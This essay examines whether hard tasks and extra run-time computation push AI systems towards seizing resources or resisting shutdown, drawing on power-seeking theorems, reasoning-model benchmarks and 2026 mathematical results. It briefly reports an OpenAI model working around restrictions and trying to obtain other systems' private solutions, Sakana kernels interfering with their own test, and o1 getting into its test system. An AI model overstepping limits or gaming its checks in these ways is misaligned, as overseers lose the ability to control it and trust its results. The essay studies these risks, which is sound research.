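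The best answer on Bensinger's side came from a commenter who compared plans to arrangements of gas particles. Someone closing an opening between two containers of gas will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle could do it in principle, but the rarity of such arrangements still explains why an ordinary person fails. Similarly, if most programs that lead to whole-brain emulation kill everyone, that might explain why a real attempt would go badly, though the commenter took no firm view on whether it does.

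The gas analogy is a fair reason to think we can learn something from counting plans. But counting works for gas because nobody sorts the particles, whereas developers train their systems to favour some plans and avoid others. The count would be most informative about situations that the developers' training and testing had missed.

### One end state against three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to count possible goals for agents that move between states and receive a reward in each.

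Suppose an agent has to turn left or right. Turning left leads to one end state, where the agent stays forever. Turning right lets it choose among three others. The four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is optimal three times in four. If the left-hand state is shutdown and there are 99 end states on the right, avoiding shutdown is optimal 99 times in 100.

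A similar result holds without random draws. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, within every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour that action as strictly favour the alternative.

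Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent can observe which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its long-run average reward.
- The long-run outcomes available on one side include a copy of those on the other, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns one set into part of the other.
- Any remaining outcomes involve none of the states in these two sets.

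The agent then tends to end up on the side with the larger set. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when several other lasting states are available.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward available from there, and E is an average over reward functions. As in Holtman's planner, γ makes later rewards count for less. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an end state has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice of two end states has a power close to 2/3 when γ is close to 1.

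An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. The tendency to seek power also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only its next reward, and when rewards are drawn independently, it has no tendency to favor either action.

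The theorem's main limitation is that it counts rearrangements of rewards, while developers choose rewards for a purpose. Suppose a planner's reward depends only on the speed of a finished chip. If the chip is equally fast whether the planner stays on or is switched off afterwards, both states have the same reward and the planner gains nothing by staying on. Drawing each state's reward independently almost never produces such a tie. It also misses goals that favour resources much more strongly, such as making as many chips as possible.

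Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from others. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to lead to humanity's disempowerment, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version that strong.

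### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely act optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if rearranging its settings, such as its rewards, can move its choice from one group of outcomes to another.

They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man in which the player can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If a set of rewards makes dying best, swapping the reward for dying with the reward for either fruit makes staying alive best. More generally, suppose that each setting that leads to group A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to group B, and that no two settings in A share a rearrangement. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that lead to B as to A. In the earlier example with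 one end state against three, n is 3, which again gives three-quarters.

The theorem covers any decision-maker whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. This includes a planner that picks at random among all the options above a threshold, so settling for "good enough" doesn't remove the tendency.

Retargetability also requires skill. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the early learning algorithm DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no reward could lead it to outcomes elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, was much better at exploring, and Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably much more retargetable. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so more inclined to seek power.

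But the result depends on whether the rearranged rewards are for particular moves or for the rooms the player eventually reaches. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings reward moves, most of them favour one of the four that kill the player. If they reward rooms, most favour the ladder, and the theorem predicts survival instead of death. Researchers therefore have to show that a trained system's goals concern distant outcomes before using the theorem to predict its behaviour.

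Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also excludes systems that can't be retargeted in the relevant way. A model might accept any task but refuse to seize servers to complete it. It could be retargeted between tasks, but not towards outcomes that require seizing servers. The theorem neither rules out such a model nor shows how to train one.

### Changing the assumptions

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow drops the assumption that one side of the choice contains a copy of the other. He gives an agent randomly selected desires and asks which choices they favour in a much wider range of decisions. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more options for later, in line with Turner's result, and another towards preserving the agent's own desires, as Bostrom predicted. He also finds a bias towards leaving less to chance. He doesn't find a general bias towards self-preservation,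 self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

Chance can greatly weaken the appeal of extra options. In the example with three end states on the right, suppose each of these becomes a coin toss between two outcomes, with all rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Turning right is then best 67.5 per cent of the time instead of 75. If each becomes a lottery over very many outcomes, all three have an expected reward close to 0.5, and turning right is best only about half the time. So extra options matter most to an agent that can predict and control their outcomes. A more capable agent would be better at both, which limits how reassuring Gallow's result is about future systems.

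Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, questions whether options can be ranked by power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he concludes that the claim that power is useful for many goals has some truth but may not predict much. Suppose one option gives an agent a thousand computers and another gives it an ally in government. Which brings more power depends on the agent's goals, so a forecaster who doesn't know them can't say which option it will choose. The problem is smaller for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. The claim is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of systems close to taking over than that of the far more limited systems that come before them.

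In their 2025 essay, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent doesn't pursue each instrumental goal in isolation, because each comes with pressure not to disrupt the others that serve the same end. Someone whose only aim in life is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while he is out buying cocoa, he does care about the oven, the eggs and the milk, because he still needs them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles the cooperative behaviour that people want from a correctable AI, and they raise the possibility of building a system whose goals are all instrumental.

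Turner and colleagues similarly expect most goals to favour not breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. Instrumental reasoning can therefore make an agent careful as well as acquisitive.

This pressure affects how an agent gathers resources more than whether it gathers them. The baker still gets the cocoa, and he has reason to protect the oven only until the cake is ready, even if a neighbour depends on it too. An AI that needs engineers to run its laboratory has a reason to keep them safe until it can replace them, but that need gives it no reason to let them cancel the project. The pressure protects people more reliably if the project needs them throughout, or if the final goal already includes them.

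### When acquiring more is worth it

A simple model shows when these considerations favour taking resources. Suppose an agent values completing its task at 1, and has a chance p of completing it with what it already has. Taking more resources raises the chance to P, but with probability s someone stops the agent and the task fails. The attempt also costs c, and does damage of value h to the agent's other goals. Taking the resources is better if

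(1 − s)P − c − h > p.

The last three columns show how large s can be before the agent does better by leaving the resources alone.

| Task | Chance of success without and with more resources | No cost | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.05, damage to other goals 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% and 99.9% | 0.9% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| Hard, resources help a lot | 1% and 50% | 98% | 88% | Never worth it |
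| Hard, resources help little | 1% and 1.1% | 9% | Never worth it | Never worth it |

Difficulty gives an agent much more reason to seek resources, but only when more resources would overcome it. An agent that will probably fail without them has little to lose by being caught trying to get them. If the task is hard because nobody has had the right idea, and more computers would barely help find one, even a small drawback outweighs the benefit of acquiring them.

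The same inequality applies to avoiding shutdown, which helps an agent most when it can't finish its task before the halt, as with the six-step planner with a target of 12. If the permitted budget is large enough for the task, theft offers little advantage. Tarsney's agent close to absolute power does have an incentive to take more, because hardly anybody could stop it and it would lose little by doing so.

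An agent's other goals can outweigh the benefit of extra resources. Extra resources can raise a plan's value by at most 1, so an agent that counts the damage from taking them as worse than 1 will leave them alone, however hard the task is. But a search that scores plans only on the task sets h to zero, even if its designers care about other things.

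## Whether more computation at run time means broader search

A search that scores plans only on the task will select a plan that takes resources only if its plan space includes such plans. More computation makes a search deeper. If it also made the search broader, cheaper computing would push AI systems towards open-ended search even if nobody wanted that.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and methods based on search or learning overtook these programs as computation became cheaper.

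The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, combined with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

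None of these examples widened the space of possible plans. Deep Blue chose among the same legal moves as the programs it replaced, and a speech recogniser doesn't plan at all. The researchers had removed advice about which moves are worth considering. Removing it can widen a search within the rules, which people still supplied. DeepMind's Go programs, for example, found good moves that human teaching would have discouraged.

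Sutton's advice favours generality in another way. He wants researchers to build in only the methods for making discoveries, because the world is too complicated to write down. Anyone who follows this advice will prefer one system that can learn any subject to a separate system for each, and that system will probably have a broad world model. But his historical examples are about giving systems hints on how to solve a problem, not about limiting what they may do. For example, being restricted to legal moves did not make AlphaZero worse at chess.

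### What look-ahead was worth in board games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) measured how much search helped AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing itself. With five seconds of search per move, the program earned a rating of 5,185. When it played its neural network's most probable move without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. If the usual formula holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

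The network was still nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion and was rated 3,144. But the network's strength also came from search, because it was trained to predict the moves that AlphaGo Zero's search selected.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training computation can replace run-time computation, using about 200 networks trained by AlphaZero's method to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation reduced the run-time computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. A program that searched 225 positions per move could therefore play equally well searching 15 after ten times the training, or one after a hundred times. Jones suggests that a given amount of computation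 achieves more at run time because it has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play in every position.

Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time. Christiano had pointed out that the same thing happens in a much simpler game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to their computation and the highest number wins. If Hex works like this, more computation means more draws from the same pool, which improves the best draw but doesn't add new numbers to the pool.

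However, the pool may already contain an instrumental strategy. Suppose the six-step planner picks plans at random from its 64 and keeps the one that makes the most progress. If it picks one plan, that plan opens with two COPYs a quarter of the time. If it picks 20, the plan it keeps opens with two COPYs at least 86 per cent of the time, because it has probably found one of the six plans that reach the hard target, all of which open that way. The plan space is the same in both cases, so deeper search can be enough to bring out an instrumental strategy if whoever defined the space included it.

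### How a language model spends computation

A language model can in principle write any plan that can be put into words, so its plan space is enormous even without extra run-time computation. Developers use that extra computation in four main ways, and often combine them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its first widely used reasoning model, gives figures for several of them.

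In long reasoning, the model writes out its working before it answers, and each line can build on, check or abandon earlier ones. On 366 competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 got 61.8 per cent right and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which normally answers without long working, got 24.7 per cent right with an average of 711 tokens. Long reasoning compares plans when the model tries one approach, sees where it leads and switches to another, but not when it carefully carries out a single calculation.

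Repeated sampling runs a model on the same question many times, and no attempt uses the results of another. Sampling alone doesn't compare plans, and a majority vote compares only final answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent with single attempts and 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, because most of its answers were wrong.

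In verification, a checker (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts and keeps the best. Sampling and verification together make a complete plan search. At least one of R1's 64 attempts was right on 90 per cent of the AIME problems, so a perfect checker would have beaten the vote by 3.3 points. With a checker, extra computation can also find unusual plans. A plan that the model proposes once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 10,000. Choosing the best of several trusted proposals puts a bound on harm, but more attempts loosen that bound.

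Tree search divides an answer into steps and extends several unfinished answers at once. A second model, the value model, estimates how promising each one is, and the search devotes more computation to those with higher estimates. The search therefore compares plans before they are complete, much as AlphaGo Zero compares positions.

### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

Because tree search had worked so well in Go, Guo and colleagues tried it with a language model. They had the model mark the steps in its reasoning, used a value model to guide a search over those steps, and trained both models on the answers the search found. They repeated this process, hoping each round would improve the next, as in AlphaGo Zero.

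The tree search didn't work well enough. The number of possible continuations grows far faster for text than for chess, where a position allows a few dozen moves. The team limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but it then sometimes got stuck on an answer that was better than similar answers but still poor. The value model was also hard to train, because half-finished arguments are difficult to judge, and its mistakes misdirected every later step. Guo and colleagues concluded that tree search can help at run time with a good value model, but that using it to make a model improve itself remained a significant challenge. They kept a simpler method, which rewards the model for correct final answers and lets it learn how to use its intermediate steps.

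DeepSeek did not claim that tree search could never succeed, and others soon returned to it. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a way of using tree search during reinforcement learning that gave the best average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Still, DeepSeek's tree search failed because the space was too broad, which is a reason to doubt that computation can easily be turned into a systematic search of such spaces. R1 kept its search small by learning which few approaches to try.

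### New solutions or likelier ones

Training of this kind widens the range of plans that a run-time search can reach if it teaches the model solutions it could never have produced before. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, the search gets faster but no broader. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

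Which model does better can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 60 per cent and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 3 to 30 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost always solves A and solves B 92 per cent of the time, while the trained model still solves only A. The 2025 paper reports this pattern across several families of models and concludes that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the originals.

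Guo and colleagues give reinforcement learning more credit. They think it lets a model discover ways of reasoning that human examples leave out, and that long chains of reasoning would have gone largely unexplored without it. But they come close to their critics' view when they write that the original model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for training to pick out and strengthen.

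Pass@k has a weakness too. It counts lucky guesses as solutions, so it can exaggerate what the original model could do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time.

A later experiment did expand the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Scores rose both when the model had one attempt at each problem and when it had 256. The new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, though, so this result doesn't show that a model can find them just by searching harder. These small-scale comparisons also can't settle whether much larger training runs can produce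 new ways of reasoning without a teacher.

### Larger budgets in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute has made the most thorough comparison of run-time budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, usually far more than other testers do. When its text grew too long, a model replaced the earlier part with its own summary, a step called compaction. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

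The benefit of a larger token budget varied widely by task. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained more, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably.

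The gains did not depend on a broad set of actions. The models had no tools for the exam questions except a way to submit answers, while for the software tasks they could run any command on a test computer. The software tasks started from a much larger budget, which explains part of the difference in gains, but the exam results show that a model can use 5 million tokens productively without any new kind of action.

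Feedback mattered more. When the testers told a model whether each exam answer was right, further submissions raised its score by 25.2 points over its first submission. Without feedback, they raised it by 9.3 points, and even that is generous because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right, whether or not the model could identify the correct one.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found the same difficulty in ten leading models. Longer runs stopped helping after a while, and parallel attempts often produced a right answer that the model then failed to choose. The tests did not include compaction, which may explain why long runs helped less. The models also did substantially worse as general agents than in tests built around one domain. One would expect this drop if a wider choice of actions makes search harder, and more computation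 did not remove it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a system's ability to explore. It consists of turn-based games that come with no instructions, so a player has to act, work out the rules and guess the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, when the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

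Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games, with a different harness, the program that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

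| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter's better memory let Astra score higher with no extra reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. It also reduced token use by 49 per cent on the games that Astra solved with both.

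The choice of harness also makes progress easy to exaggerate. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retained reasoning and compaction made a large difference to Sol's score. The software project Strands Agents later claimed 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, though the figure is self-reported.

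With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra won without trying everything, using fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need much more exploration than people. In its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and then planned with them, in lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This is good evidence against the idea that such systems can only reuse stored solutions, since the games were unfamiliar and Astra had to build a world model before it could plan.

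ARC Prize's game-based test is weaker evidence about open-ended search, because the player has a short list of controls, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

In a further trial, Astra could also write and run its own code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. It built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. Veedrac had imagined a model that writes its own search program when asked for a better answer, and Astra did roughly that. ARC Prize found no sign that it tried to leave the sandbox.

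### Who widens the plan space

In each of these cases, a person decided what the system could do, and no model gained internet access by being given more computation. DeepSeek-R1 had no search engine or calculator, so it could not rent a server even if it spent 18,000 tokens thinking about it. Guo and colleagues expected to add tools in the next version, and suggested that later systems might use compilers, search engines and chemical or biological reagents to test their answers. The memory that helped Astra so much was a matter of "two settings", in the words of OpenAI's title. McFadyen and colleagues chose how long their models could work.

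More computation gives people a reason to provide models with tools and memory. Extra attempts help most when the model can find out which ones worked, and running code or looking up a fact is often the easiest way to do that. A long task needs memory so that later work can build on earlier work. Someone who has paid for 30 million tokens will want the model to be able to use them, and there is also commercial pressure to offer more capable agents.

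People also rarely know everything a tool allows. Sakana's kernels interfered with their own test, and o1 got into the system running its security test. Neither case involved a new tool. More computation makes such discoveries more likely, just as picking 20 plans instead of one made the six-step planner more likely to copy its machines.

Adding computation doesn't by itself add actions to a plan space, but it lets the search try more of the available ones. A developer can safely add computation to a search over chess moves. But if the plans can use a general-purpose computer, a restriction that held during a short run may fail in a longer one, because the longer search has more chances to find something the developer overlooked.

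## Hard mathematics as a test of the claim

A system can do hard, new work in mathematics without acting on the world, because it needs no laboratory or help from others. If difficulty alone pushed AI systems towards taking resources and resisting limits, it should do so in mathematics too. Early in his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

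### What each of them expected

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems set by another system. He expected it to become far better than people at this without forming any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little, but that skill at proofs, like other skills, might spread to manipulating people. He added that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that multiplying large numbers takes no goal-directed reasoning, but that such reasoning can apply to thought itself, as when someone works towards a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

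Yudkowsky nonetheless described an AI mathematician that might be safe. It would memorise a huge number of shallow patterns by practising against itself, and a separate search like AlphaZero's would guide it. He thought it might prove something slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture (a famous claim about whole numbers), without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Ngo instead had in mind a system that understood mathematics *more* deeply than people do but perhaps understood little else.

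Yudkowsky thought that superhuman skill at proving theorems would plausibly generalize to taking over the world more slowly than other skills would, especially if the search was separate from the learned patterns. He said he would switch to research on theorem proving at once if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, but he didn't know of any proof that would.

### Two ways to find a proof

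AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, is close to the system Yudkowsky described. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Suppose it has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). It can choose a command for proof by induction, which replaces this goal with two smaller ones. The first is to show that the claim holds for n = 0. The second is to show that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. Since the next odd number is 2n + 1, the second comes down to

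n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²,

and one more command finishes it with ordinary algebra. Lean rejects any command that doesn't follow from the rules.

AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, uses a neural network to guide a tree search. The network suggests commands and estimates how hard the remaining goals are. It learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements that another model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on many variations of each problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the six problems, though people had to translate them into Lean first and it took up to three days on one of them.

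AlphaProof's search is deep but not broad. Its proofs contain the goals within goals that Yudkowsky mentioned, as when induction turns one goal into two. But every goal is a mathematical statement, and no Lean command in such a proof acquires outside resources, such as a rented server.

A general language model reasons in prose instead, as DeepSeek-R1 does, and nothing checks each step. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems within the normal time limit, without the internet or any tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, one OpenAI researcher said the company had not built the model for this task, and another said the same reinforcement learning system had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user.

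Three former Olympiad winners graded those proofs, and research-level proofs are harder to grade. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten specialised research problems and reported that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). A model can reduce some of the need for this review by translating its proof into Lean afterwards, which combines the two methods.

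### Problems with and without known answers

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch AI had corrected many faulty FrontierMath problems in the meantime, so the two scores come from different versions of the test.

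Problems that nobody has solved are a better test of new work. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered important and difficult, all posed by Paul Erdős. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean verified. They had a library of papers and mathematical software but no internet access. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

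Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which do not count towards its benchmark score. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. It solved one of them in all six attempts, for as little as $47. It made 172 attempts on most of the other problems and never succeeded.

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, of which the successful ones accounted for less than $5,500. Most of these problems therefore resemble the hard tasks for which extra resources help little, at least at budgets of this size. But these results may understate what Astra can do, because a Lean proof can be far longer than the original argument. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version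 was 1.2 million lines long.

### Manuscripts by the hundred

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results followed one fixed procedure, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each on average. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family can cover several results and OpenAI chose what to publish.

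Checking had only begun when, a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, which is good evidence that the reasoning is valid but doesn't show that a result is new or important. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

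OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model. If someone at OpenAI had suggested in the prompt which method to try, the model would have had far less searching to do.

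### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month earlier OpenAI had claimed a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

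OpenAI started with easier, related problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of these, and the company then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents reached a proof after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and that another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. OpenAI said the work cost millions of dollars.

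OpenAI published both the written proof and the Lean version. Lean can confirm that the steps follow, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. When OpenAI announced the result in September, nobody independent had verified it and the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

It is also unclear how much the agents found by themselves. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's statement that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. OpenAI thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

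If the proof holds up, the agents solved a hard problem using enormous resources that they did not have to acquire. In terms of the six-step planner, OpenAI's staff had already chosen COPY many times before the agents started work.

### Unwilling or unable

OpenAI and Epoch AI do not describe any system taking computers or resisting a limit to get one of these proofs. This is limited evidence of restraint. Outsiders can't inspect most of OpenAI's runs, and for the October manuscripts the company published only ten abridged summaries of the model's reasoning. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* describes the Navier–Stokes agents as working under strict monitoring and isolation. Astra ran out of budget on 66 of the Erdős problems in the benchmark run, so a planner aimed only at the proof might have had reason to seek more money or time. But Astra had no internet access, so the lack of any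 reported attempt doesn't show whether it would have taken resources if it could.

One model provides some evidence about which it was. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that the general-purpose model behind the unit distance result also overstepped its instructions during internal use. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it did this while working on a benchmark for training language models. In another, while working on a problem that OpenAI does not identify, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards.

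OpenAI does not say that the model overstepped any limit while working on the conjecture. If it stayed within its limits, its other behaviour makes it hard to attribute this to a general respect for them. It may have been unable to break them, or breaking them may not have helped with the proof. The case also shows that the same model can produce an important proof and work around its overseers, but not that either ability caused the other.

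### An exception, or a counterexample?

Ngo's supporters can point out that these problems were as hard and new as critics could ask for. Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of them, and systems solved them without gaining power over anybody. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that the danger comes from the strength of the search, however it is done. If so, a search strong enough to settle an old conjecture should have been dangerous, and there is no sign that this one was. Danger seems also to require a task whose success depends on events in the world.

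In 2021, before any of these results, Yudkowsky called theorem proving one of the likelier places for a safe superhuman system, so the results do little to refute his view. But the system he had in mind combined shallow patterns with a separate search. AlphaProof fits that description fairly well, but the models behind the unit distance disproof and the October manuscripts do not. They are general models that work in prose, and at least one of them also acts as an agent. If such a model can do mathematics safely, the exception he made for theorem proving is wider than he described.

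The same fact gives Yudkowsky's side some support. He expected people to find general systems first, and these results did not come from the kind of system Ngo imagined, a mathematician that understands its subject deeply and little else. The fact is much weaker evidence that mathematical skill spreads to other skills by itself, since developers trained these models on many subjects from the beginning.

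The results are strong evidence against the idea that difficulty is enough to produce harmful strategies. They are much weaker evidence about curing a disease, where taking a laboratory's equipment could help.

### A more telling experiment

Yudkowsky thought science was more dangerous than theorem proving, partly because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A fair test would include answers that people have to understand and judge, along with the hypotheses and experiments he also named.

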